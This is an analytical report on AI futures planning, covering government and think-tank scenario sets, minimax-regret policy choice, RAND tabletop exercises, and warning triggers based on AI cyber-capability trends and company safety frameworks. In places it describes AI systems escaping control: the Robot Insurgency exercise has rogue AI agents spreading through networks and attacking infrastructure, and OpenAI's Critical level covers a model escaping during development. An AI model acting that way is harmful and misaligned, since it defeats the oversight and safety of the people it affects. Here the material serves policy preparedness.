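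Analysts at RAND developed scenario planning in the 1960s, and Shell's use of it from the 1970s made it popular in business, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019). In the early 1970s, Shell's planners wrote several scenarios, including one in which the oil-producing states restricted supply and another in which growth continued without a crisis. When the oil embargo came in 1973, the company's leaders had already worked through the scenario of restricted supply, as *Polyscene* recounts (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026).

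### From a question to a set of stories

A scenario exercise starts with a question and a date, such as how a health ministry should prepare for the AI of 2030. Participants list the forces that could change the answer, then rate each one for importance and uncertainty. Important but fairly predictable forces, such as an ageing population, go into every scenario. Forces that are both important and uncertain become the drivers, and their outcomes differ between scenarios.

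The simplest scenario sets combine two drivers with two possible outcomes each, which makes four stories. Each extra driver doubles the number, so nine drivers give 512 combinations. To reduce them, many teams use morphological analysis, in which they check outcomes in pairs and discard any combination containing two that can't occur together. Nine drivers form 36 pairs, each with four possible pairs of outcomes, so a team makes 144 judgements instead of 512. Ruling out just one pair of outcomes removes a quarter of all the combinations.

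The writers pick a handful of the remaining combinations and explain how the world could get to each one. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual standards for these stories, which should be possible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision and a challenge to what the organisation expects. The stories should also differ in structure, not just vary one base case. They need not be likely, and planners generally treat them all as equally plausible. Finally, officials test each policy against every story to find out where it would fail and what they would have to change.

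### Britain's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, consulted more than 70 experts for a set of scenarios that informed the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) uses five drivers, scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Capability | Use by people and firms | Safety | Public access | International cooperation |
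|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The team began with the 32 combinations of extreme outcomes and cut them to 13 by checking which outcomes could occur together. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so the result is weak evidence of which futures they thought likely.

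All five scenarios leave out new British government policy so that departments can test their own. The office also deliberately excluded largely favourable futures, which may be why no scenario scores above 3 for cooperation. The closest to a plateau is AI Disappoints, in which AI improves more slowly than many expected and investors look for the next big development. None of the five summaries depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and they describe where AI stands in 2030 more than how it got there.

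The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the AI Disappoints scenario, which the office no longer considered a good description of slow progress. In the new scenario, companies find new uses for existing systems even if the most advanced abilities take longer to arrive. The update cites METR's time horizons as evidence of how fast AI has improved.

Other parts of the 2023 set came true in combinations that no single scenario describes. A few American companies still lead, as in the two scenarios with capable AI and little public access. But developers now release an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) about three months after a closed model of equal ability, which is closer to the scenarios with wide access. The office had said the real future would probably contain elements of every scenario, which is sensible but means events can hardly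 prove the set wrong.

The update separates job losses from the use of AI, which makes six drivers, and groups its five scenarios by the pace of progress.

| Scenario in 2026 | Closest scenario in 2023 | Capability in 2023 set | Capability in 2026 set | Progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | Slows after 2028 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 1 | Slows after 2028 |
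| Augmented Growth | none | none | 3 | Continues |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Continues |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Accelerates sharply |

The average capability score fell from 3.6 to 2.6 despite more than two years of rapid progress, but scores are relative to the date of each exercise. Even a 1 in the new set means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In Slow Burn, the new set's slowest future, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity but still struggles with open-ended work.

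Take-Off contains something close to a jump, in which AI systems automate AI research and set off rapid self-improvement. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Slow Burn allows for a later jump. Its outlook to 2040 warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, the danger Leicht described. The five paths mostly divide in 2028 and 2029, so officials will learn little about which one they are on from the pace of progress in 2026 and 2027.

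Whether the middle path continues the current trend depends on how reliable the AI has to be. In that path, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. At the seven-month doubling time that the office cites, models would reach a one-month horizon around May 2028, but only with a 50% success rate. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon was 70 minutes, so models would need 7.2 doublings and would reach a month in spring 2030 at the same pace. With METR's faster doubling time of 89 days, even the 80% horizon would reach a month in late 2027. On that faster trend, the path that the office calls a continuation is a slowdown. The office points out that it drew on several kinds of evidence and did not extrapolate any single benchmark.

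It also says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the report's scope, yet some of its findings are forecasts. For example, it predicts that a few companies will keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete at the top.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

A think tank in Brussels, the Centre for Future Generations, worked on a set called "Advanced AI: Possible Futures" from August 2024 to April 2025. It started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that seemed least dependent on one another:

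- AI agents that can reliably do common office tasks
- AI that speeds up the whole of AI research at least threefold
- safeguards that prevent large-scale misuse
- a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- one developer at least a year ahead of all others
- public release of a model trained with more than 10^27 operations
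- large government projects in both the United States and China to win an AI race
- a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions to restrict the most powerful AI

The team treated each factor as something that either happens or doesn't, which gave 512 combinations. It then discarded the ones it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded an arms race in any world where AI has not yet automated AI research, which removed 128 combinations on its own. That rule is debatable, because governments could start racing as soon as they expect AI to automate research.

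The team dropped some combinations for practical reasons. It thought powerful open models might well exist without large-scale misuse, but left that future out because planning for misuse was more useful to policymakers. A future missing from the set is therefore not necessarily improbable.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a new AI winter to an "intelligence explosion". They differ mainly in whether automated research makes progress fast and whether one developer dominates. In Big AI, for example, a few companies sell highly capable agents that still need human supervision. This scenario ends either with an economy full of digital workers or with the companies becoming too powerful even for governments to challenge.

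The set includes both a plateau and fast growth, but its nine factors do not include the most abrupt jump, a "discontinuous take-off" in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team considered this factor but left it out because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance that AI pursues the wrong goals. The speed also matters in itself, because a government with only a month to respond would have to rely on the powers and people it already has, whereas two years would let it pass laws and train staff.

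In the plateau story, developers run short of high-quality text, investment dries up and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. Its prediction that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026 was a good one. Its funding prediction was badly wrong. External funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and the largest technology companies planned to invest about 75% more in 2026. Progress did not stall either, since the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026. The story also wrongly predicted that a European company would almost match the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025.

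The story's explanation for the stall has held up better than the date it gave. In the story, AI companies train agents with automatic checkers, and the skills do not carry over well to work that software can't check. METR found in November 2026 that models did worse on work calling for judgement, which fits this explanation, so the same weakness could still slow progress later.

Both endings begin when a company trains a model using five times more computing power than any earlier public model. In one, the gains are modest and AI shares crash, but people keep using cheap, familiar tools. In the other, the training run succeeds after a long stall. A rival releases a similar model with open weights, hackers remove its safeguards and cyberattacks spread. A chart of progress up to mid-2027 would not have revealed this second ending's jump after a plateau.

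METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that AI research had probably not reached the fast scenarios' threefold speed-up by October 2026.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes four plausible futures for AI, ordered from stalled to accelerated development, in the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The scenarios draw on experts' views and on the OECD's own trial scale of AI abilities. The paper also contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

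A scenario in which AI stays at its 2026 level would test plans more severely than any scenario in the British update. Suppose an agency leaves vacancies unfilled because it expects better AI to do the work by 2030. That plan might work in Slow Burn, where AI keeps improving for two more years and then slows, but it would fail if AI stopped improving in 2026.

The paper came out in February 2026, so events have had little time to test it. The continued rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index shows that progress had not stalled by September, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028. A set ordered by speed is easy to monitor, because one good measure of ability can show which path AI is on. The British and Brussels sets need several measures, but officials can learn more from them about who controls the technology and what people do with it.

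The three sets are not independent. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, advised on the British update. The Centre for Future Generations took the British scenarios as support for its choice of method and sought feedback from the group behind AI 2027. If all three sets contain a slowdown caused by scarce data or computing power, this is partly because their authors read and advised one another.

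### Mapping 30 to 50 scenarios

When a scenario set contains five separate stories, readers can miss the steps that the stories share. Scenario network mapping typically handles 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight in traditional exercises, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice. About 20 people meet for several days, write many small scenarios, and draw arrows from causes to effects. Planners can follow the resulting network in either direction.

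The British update shows why this could help. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts the chip trade and computing power runs short, so businesses switch to cheap open models that criminals can also use. In Augmented Growth, people keep their jobs partly because there isn't enough computing power to automate everything. On a map, both chains would pass through the same shortage. A planner would see that the shortage alone doesn't indicate which future is coming, and would look for the next step, such as a shift to open models.

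The method takes a great deal of work. Forty scenarios have 1,560 possible arrows between them, so participants can draw only those that occur to them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed the method for mapping routes to human-level AI, and their paper does not report a trial. They were responding to a 2009 workshop where 13 specialists tried to agree on a roadmap and failed, largely because researchers tended to favour the route that matched their own work. The workshop produced seven milestones instead, from learning to play any video game to holding an ordinary job. A larger map would include every researcher's favourite route but would not show which one is right.

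### Choosing a policy by its greatest regret

Scenarios without probabilities can still guide a choice. One rule is to pick the policy whose worst mistake would be smallest. The regret of policy a in future s is the gap between the best result available in that future and the result of a. With V as the net benefit:

R(a, s) = max_b V(b, s) − V(a, s)

Suppose a health service can wait until 2030 before buying AI, buy it in stages with the right to stop each year, or sign a ten-year contract to rebuild all its systems around AI. The invented figures below are net benefits in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

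| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Jump | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 0 (80) | −60 (160) | 160 |
| Buy in stages | −10 (10) | 50 (30) | 40 (60) | 60 |
| Ten-year contract | −70 (70) | 80 (0) | 100 (0) | 70 |

Buying in stages has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best policy in any of the three futures. If all three were equally likely, the contract would have the highest average benefit, at about £37 million compared with £27 million for buying in stages. If steady progress and a jump are equally likely, the contract is better as long as the chance of a plateau is below about 43%. The health service therefore only needs to know whether the chance of a plateau is above or below that level, and a rough forecast may be enough for that.

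The rule's choice also depends heavily on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds an emergency programme that would gain 200 million in a jump and 20 million with steady progress, but lose 150 million in a plateau. Its greatest regret is 150 million, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best result in a jump, which increases the greatest regret to 160 million for buying in stages and 100 million for the contract. The rule now selects the contract because the list includes an option that the health service has rejected.

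Removing a scenario can matter even more, since the contract has no regret without the plateau. The Government Office for Science reports that Britain's Department of Health and Social Care made a similar cut when it adapted the national scenarios. The department assumed highly capable AI and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, leaving out both scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that its main question was how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. The exercise can expose many weaknesses in a plan, but it is unlikely to reveal that the department is paying too much for AI that arrives late.

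### Whether scenarios help

The usual evidence for scenario planning is Shell's experience before the oil embargo. It shows that the method can work, but it is one company's success, and people have little reason to retell the many exercises that prepared managers for events that never happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from statistical and judgement-based forecasting. A scenario without a probability can't be scored like a forecast, so nobody can use such scenarios to build the kind of track record that superforecasters have.

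The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government use its 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find them useful, but not that their policies improved. To test whether the scenarios improve policy, researchers would need to compare similar teams that planned with and without them.

Experiments have tested the narrower claim that scenarios correct biases in judgement. These include tunnel vision, or paying too much attention to familiar futures, and anchoring, or staying close to the first assumption one hears. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and warn that both biases can occur in scenario workshops.

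Scenario exercises can also create a bias. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such exercises on experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. When experts spelled out how different futures could come about, they raised the probability of each one, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. If a group gives five such futures 30% each, for example, the total is 150%. Dividing every figure by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but it doesn't correct for vivid stories having gained more than others.

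Leaving out probabilities does not remove this problem, because readers may still infer them from how many scenarios show each outcome. One of Britain's five scenarios in 2023 had slow progress, compared with two of five in 2026. A reader who treated each scenario as equally likely would have raised the probability of slow progress from 20% to 40% during a period in which AI improved quickly.

Software can at least check whether a set covers enough futures. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program that starts from a description of the world and finds every outcome that a limited number of permitted events can produce. They gave it six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs. Those five pairs included all three wars that broke out among the six countries in the next five years. Five pairs picked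 at random would include all three only about 2% of the time.

That is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the model in 2026, when they knew what had happened, and they chose the countries and the permitted events. In a second case, on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 Suez Canal blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. A fair test would be to publish a set of scenarios now and check it in five years.

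### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting questions. Planners first write contrasting stories, then look for early events that would be more likely in one story than in another. Forecasters estimate the chances of those events and revise their estimates as news comes in. The stories suggest questions that forecasters might not have thought of, and the forecasts show which story the world is moving towards.

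The gap between open and closed models would make a good question for the British set. It is about three months now, and by 2030 it is around 18 months in Transformation Economy but much narrower in Open Frontier. Suppose the chance of a gap of more than nine months at the end of 2028 is 60% if the world is heading for Transformation Economy and 10% if it is heading for Open Frontier. Seeing a gap that wide would then multiply the odds of Transformation Economy against Open Frontier by six, while seeing a smaller one would cut them by more than half.

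The British guidance tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching, but leaves them to choose the measures. The Centre for Future Generations is more specific, giving most of its nine factors a threshold that forecasters could use almost as written.

RAND's 2026 review, by Sarma and colleagues, also recommends that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising a plan around a single date. A wide spread of forecasts then becomes useful. Leaders of some AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, while the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. A planner can write a scenario for each forecast instead of averaging them.

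They also recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the dates or risks would change under different investments or diplomatic choices. Such forecasts would fill a gap in the British scenarios, which leave out government policy by design. If forecasters gave Take-Off a 15% chance under present policy and 10% with an international agreement on testing, an official could estimate that the agreement would lower the chance by five percentage points. Forecasters would have trouble scoring these estimates, however, because only one of the two policies would happen.

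Sarma and colleagues cite experience for their claims that agencies rarely plan with forecasts unless senior officials direct them to, and that plans for harder scenarios often work well in easier ones. Language models drafted most of the review, so these claims need documented cases more than usual. The second claim is plausible for better computer security or trained emergency staff, which are useful at any pace of progress. It fails for the invented ten-year contract, which is the best of the three policies if progress jumps but the worst if it plateaus.

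## Exercises and warning indicators for sudden capability gains

In RAND's "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises, 10 to 16 people, most of them playing America's top national security officials, learn that a crisis has begun and have to agree on advice for the president. They have two hours, whereas officials reading a written scenario can think about a sudden advance in AI for as long as they like.

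RAND had already used the format to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 it ran an exercise on information warfare six times in five months, revising it between runs, according to *Strategic Information Warfare*. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios when the first results came out, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

### Two hours in a simulated crisis

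*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they heard that a leading American company wanted direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. They had to judge whether to believe each claim. They also debated whether to help American companies with capital, looser energy rules or access to classified data, and whether to hold China back or seek an understanding with it.

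The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage wanted aggressive steps that would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead in return for an agreement with China. A better forecast of AGI's arrival date would not have settled their disagreement, because they did not agree on what AGI was.

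*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about a different crisis. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through networks around the world.

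The best responses to different culprits were incompatible. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks. In every run, players asked for a way to shut down only selected machines, and for a private channel to Beijing that diplomats would set up before any crisis. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

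Analysts outnumbered officials across these four runs. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and seven of those had served at the most senior level. The mix ranged from 11 officials and no analysts in one run to one official among 12 people in another.

Later exercises were larger or took place elsewhere. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

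### What an exercise can show

Exercises are good at revealing what a government lacks. If officials ask which infrastructure to disconnect first and find that nobody has a list, they have learned something useful, even if the crisis was unlikely. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises rather than through laws passed in advance, so they want to find these gaps early. It also helps that different groups kept asking for the same things.

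An exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, because the players have to accept it as a premise. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises show what people would try, but not whether it would work, because RAND writes both turns before play begins and nothing the players decide in the first turn can prevent the events of the second.

The players' requests also depend heavily on the scenario. Participants in the pandemic exercises named disease surveillance and early warning as their top need, while those facing the cyberattack wanted shutdown switches and backup systems. These results don't show which tools deserve more funding. RAND plans to repeat scenarios with players who already have some of the tools that earlier groups requested. Comparing those runs with the originals would at least show which tools change people's decisions.

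### What makes a good trigger

Indicators and triggers are meant to give some warning before a surprise, whereas the exercises begin after it has happened. An indicator is a measurement that officials follow over time, and a trigger is the result at which they change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Both would undermine plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

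Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) chose similar signs. They thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk and wanted to watch for systems that automate research or work alone for long periods. Both of RAND's examples still need a lot more detail before anyone could act on them.

The trigger of AI completing a software project of two working weeks, or 80 hours, doesn't specify how reliable the AI has to be. If time horizons doubled every seven months from Claude Opus 4.6's levels, AI would reach 80 hours around September 2027 at 50% success and around September 2029 at 80%, a difference of two years. METR's current tasks couldn't detect either event because none is longer than 30 hours.

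The research trigger needs a definition of "half". It could refer to researchers' hours, lines of code or experiments, and AI may pass 50% on one of these measures years before another. The companies hold most of the evidence, and their researchers have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Sarma and colleagues also point out that more automation might only keep progress at its present speed. They want companies to track how many experiments AI agents run, how long they last, how often the agents make mistakes and which problems researchers hand over to them. Companies could keep the figures private for now but record them in a standard form that they could later share with regulators.

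A good trigger must be observable and come early enough for the response to work. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) warn that once a technology is in use, it may be too late to shape its applications. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so evaluators need to test it before release. The trigger for expanding retraining or unemployment insurance can come later, but only if the programmes already exist, because setting them up takes years of legislative and administrative work.

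A warning indicator also needs a prepared action. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. But governments had not tied any action to those exams and benchmarks beforehand, so their inaction is weak evidence about triggers that do have a plan attached.

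One compromise is to make only cheap, reversible steps automatic. For example, a trigger could require an emergency review within 30 days and let the reviewing officials decide on expensive measures. A false alarm would then waste a few weeks of work. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) similarly calls for governments to establish how they will make decisions before AI can plan and carry out cyberattacks, since nobody knows when that will be.

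### Warning time for cyberattacks

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a measure that could serve as a trigger. Its experts estimate how long a human specialist would need for each hacking task in a set, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. The institute then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

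In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute does not know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

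Suppose a trigger is set at a level four doublings below the point of serious danger. With D as the doubling time, h as the trigger level and H as the dangerous level, the warning time is:

W = D × log₂(H/h)

Four doublings take 32 months at the November rate and about 19 months at the February rate. If the response takes two years to prepare, it would be ready eight months early at the November rate and about five months late at the February rate, even though the trigger and the dangerous level are the same.

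Officials would have to lower the trigger to keep two years of warning. The table assumes, for illustration, that the dangerous level is a task length of 16 hours. The last row shows a hypothetical faster trend.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for four doublings | Trigger level that gives two years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 32 months | 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 19 months | 28 minutes |
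| 3 months | 16 times | 12 months | 4 minutes |

If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the trigger should be less than one doubling above Claude Sonnet 4.5's level. If it is three months, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already passed the trigger level, so a preparation that takes two years would have to start immediately rather than wait for a trigger.

A one-off jump that puts a new model two doublings ahead of the 4.7-month trend cuts the 19 months of warning to about nine, but later doublings still take 4.7 months each. A faster trend shortens all the later doublings too. The institute can't yet tell which has happened, so a cautious official would plan for the faster trend until more models come out.

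The February estimate depends little on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for models since late 2024. But the institute timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Part of the change since November could also come from the period each estimate covers, because METR got a shorter doubling time when it started the trend later.

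The tasks have also become too easy to measure the best models. Only six take a specialist eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The institute can calculate a time horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which holds the models back. Without the limit, they succeed too often. A trigger set at 28 minutes would therefore meet the requirement of being observable, but one set at 16 hours would not.

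The institute also runs two "cyber ranges", which are simulated attacks on small company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one, which requires 32 steps, in six of ten attempts. It completed the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The networks have no active defenders and the attacker starts with access, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. Completing a range is still easier to interpret as a trigger than a doubling time is, because anyone can understand what it means to complete the whole attack.

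### Capability thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all require stronger protections when a model gains particular dangerous abilities. These triggers do not require anything as general as AGI, since a model could be dangerous in biology or hacking long before it could do most jobs.

Early versions of AI companies' safety policies also specified when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that achieves the same result with half the computation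 counts as a doubling.

Testing at regular increases in compute was meant to catch large gains in ability, since these usually need large increases in compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year. Without better algorithms, the fourfold increase that triggers a test would take 10 to 12 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about fivefold in that time. Better algorithms would make the tests come sooner, but companies can only estimate how much sooner.

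Training compute has become an even less reliable guide to ability since reasoning models arrived, because they can also improve by using more compute when they answer. Sarma and colleagues regard compute thresholds as useful but crude. Regulators can observe compute more easily than ability, but the same amount can produce models of very different ability, and a developer can stay just under a limit. The three-month rule in Anthropic's first policy partly addressed these problems by requiring a test even if compute had not changed.

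### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Both levels require adequate safeguards before release, but Critical also requires them during development, because the model could do harm at that stage if it escaped control or someone stole it.

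According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a release as High capability in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. Its Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards before the model's release.

The framework requires only adequate safeguards at either level, not a permanent halt. The protection the trigger provides therefore depends on whether those safeguards work, which can't be determined from the label itself.

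For outsiders, the value of a High rating as a warning depends on how soon Critical follows. If a developer's models went from High to Critical in seven months, a hospital or power company that waited for the High rating before starting a one-year security project would finish five months after the models reached Critical. The warning would help only organizations that could prepare quickly or had already started.

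OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without waiting for proof, which made the trigger earlier. But a precautionary rating doesn't show whether a model is just below the threshold or well above it, so the dates of such ratings are a poor guide to how fast abilities are advancing.

### Redefined thresholds, self-testing and missed jumps

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change. Competition could then weaken the rules just when several companies have dangerous models. But a fixed threshold may become useless as the technology develops, as benchmarks do. Companies could keep some flexibility if they published their reasons for each change and continued to report results against the old threshold,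 so that outsiders could tell whether a different result came from a change in the model or in the threshold.

Companies also do much of the testing, and they can get a low score without falsifying anything. On the cyber ranges, the AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that scores would rise further with more. A developer that stopped at 2.5 million, the institute's limit for the shorter tasks, might honestly report that its model could not complete an attack. A trigger therefore needs to specify the test conditions, such as the token limit.

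Outside evaluators are the usual remedy. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes work on more than 30 advanced systems over two years, and the institute tested Mythos Preview before its release. Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to give such organisations lasting support, because new tests soon stop being useful. But an outside evaluator depends on the developer for access and sometimes for permission to publish. Anthropic, for example, removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version of METR's October 2026 assessment of the company.

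Even a good evaluator can miss a jump in capability between tests. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both cyber ranges was a later checkpoint, or saved state, of a model the institute had already tested, and there had been no new model release to prompt another round of testing. A developer that tests only at release could miss such an improvement.

Safety margins can cover some of the gap. Anthropic's first policy was designed so that a model would set off the warning tests before it became dangerous. If tests are t months apart and the doubling time is D, ability grows between tests by a factor of:

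2^(t/D)

If capability doubles every 4.7 months and tests run every three months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.6 between tests. A threshold lower than the dangerous level by that factor would catch steady growth in time. To also cover a sudden jump of two doublings, the margin would have to be four times larger, or about 6.2. If the jump never came, the developer would reach that threshold about a year before the dangerous level. Triggering that early is reasonable if it only starts a review or stricter security, but it is a serious drawback if it stops a company from releasing a useful model.
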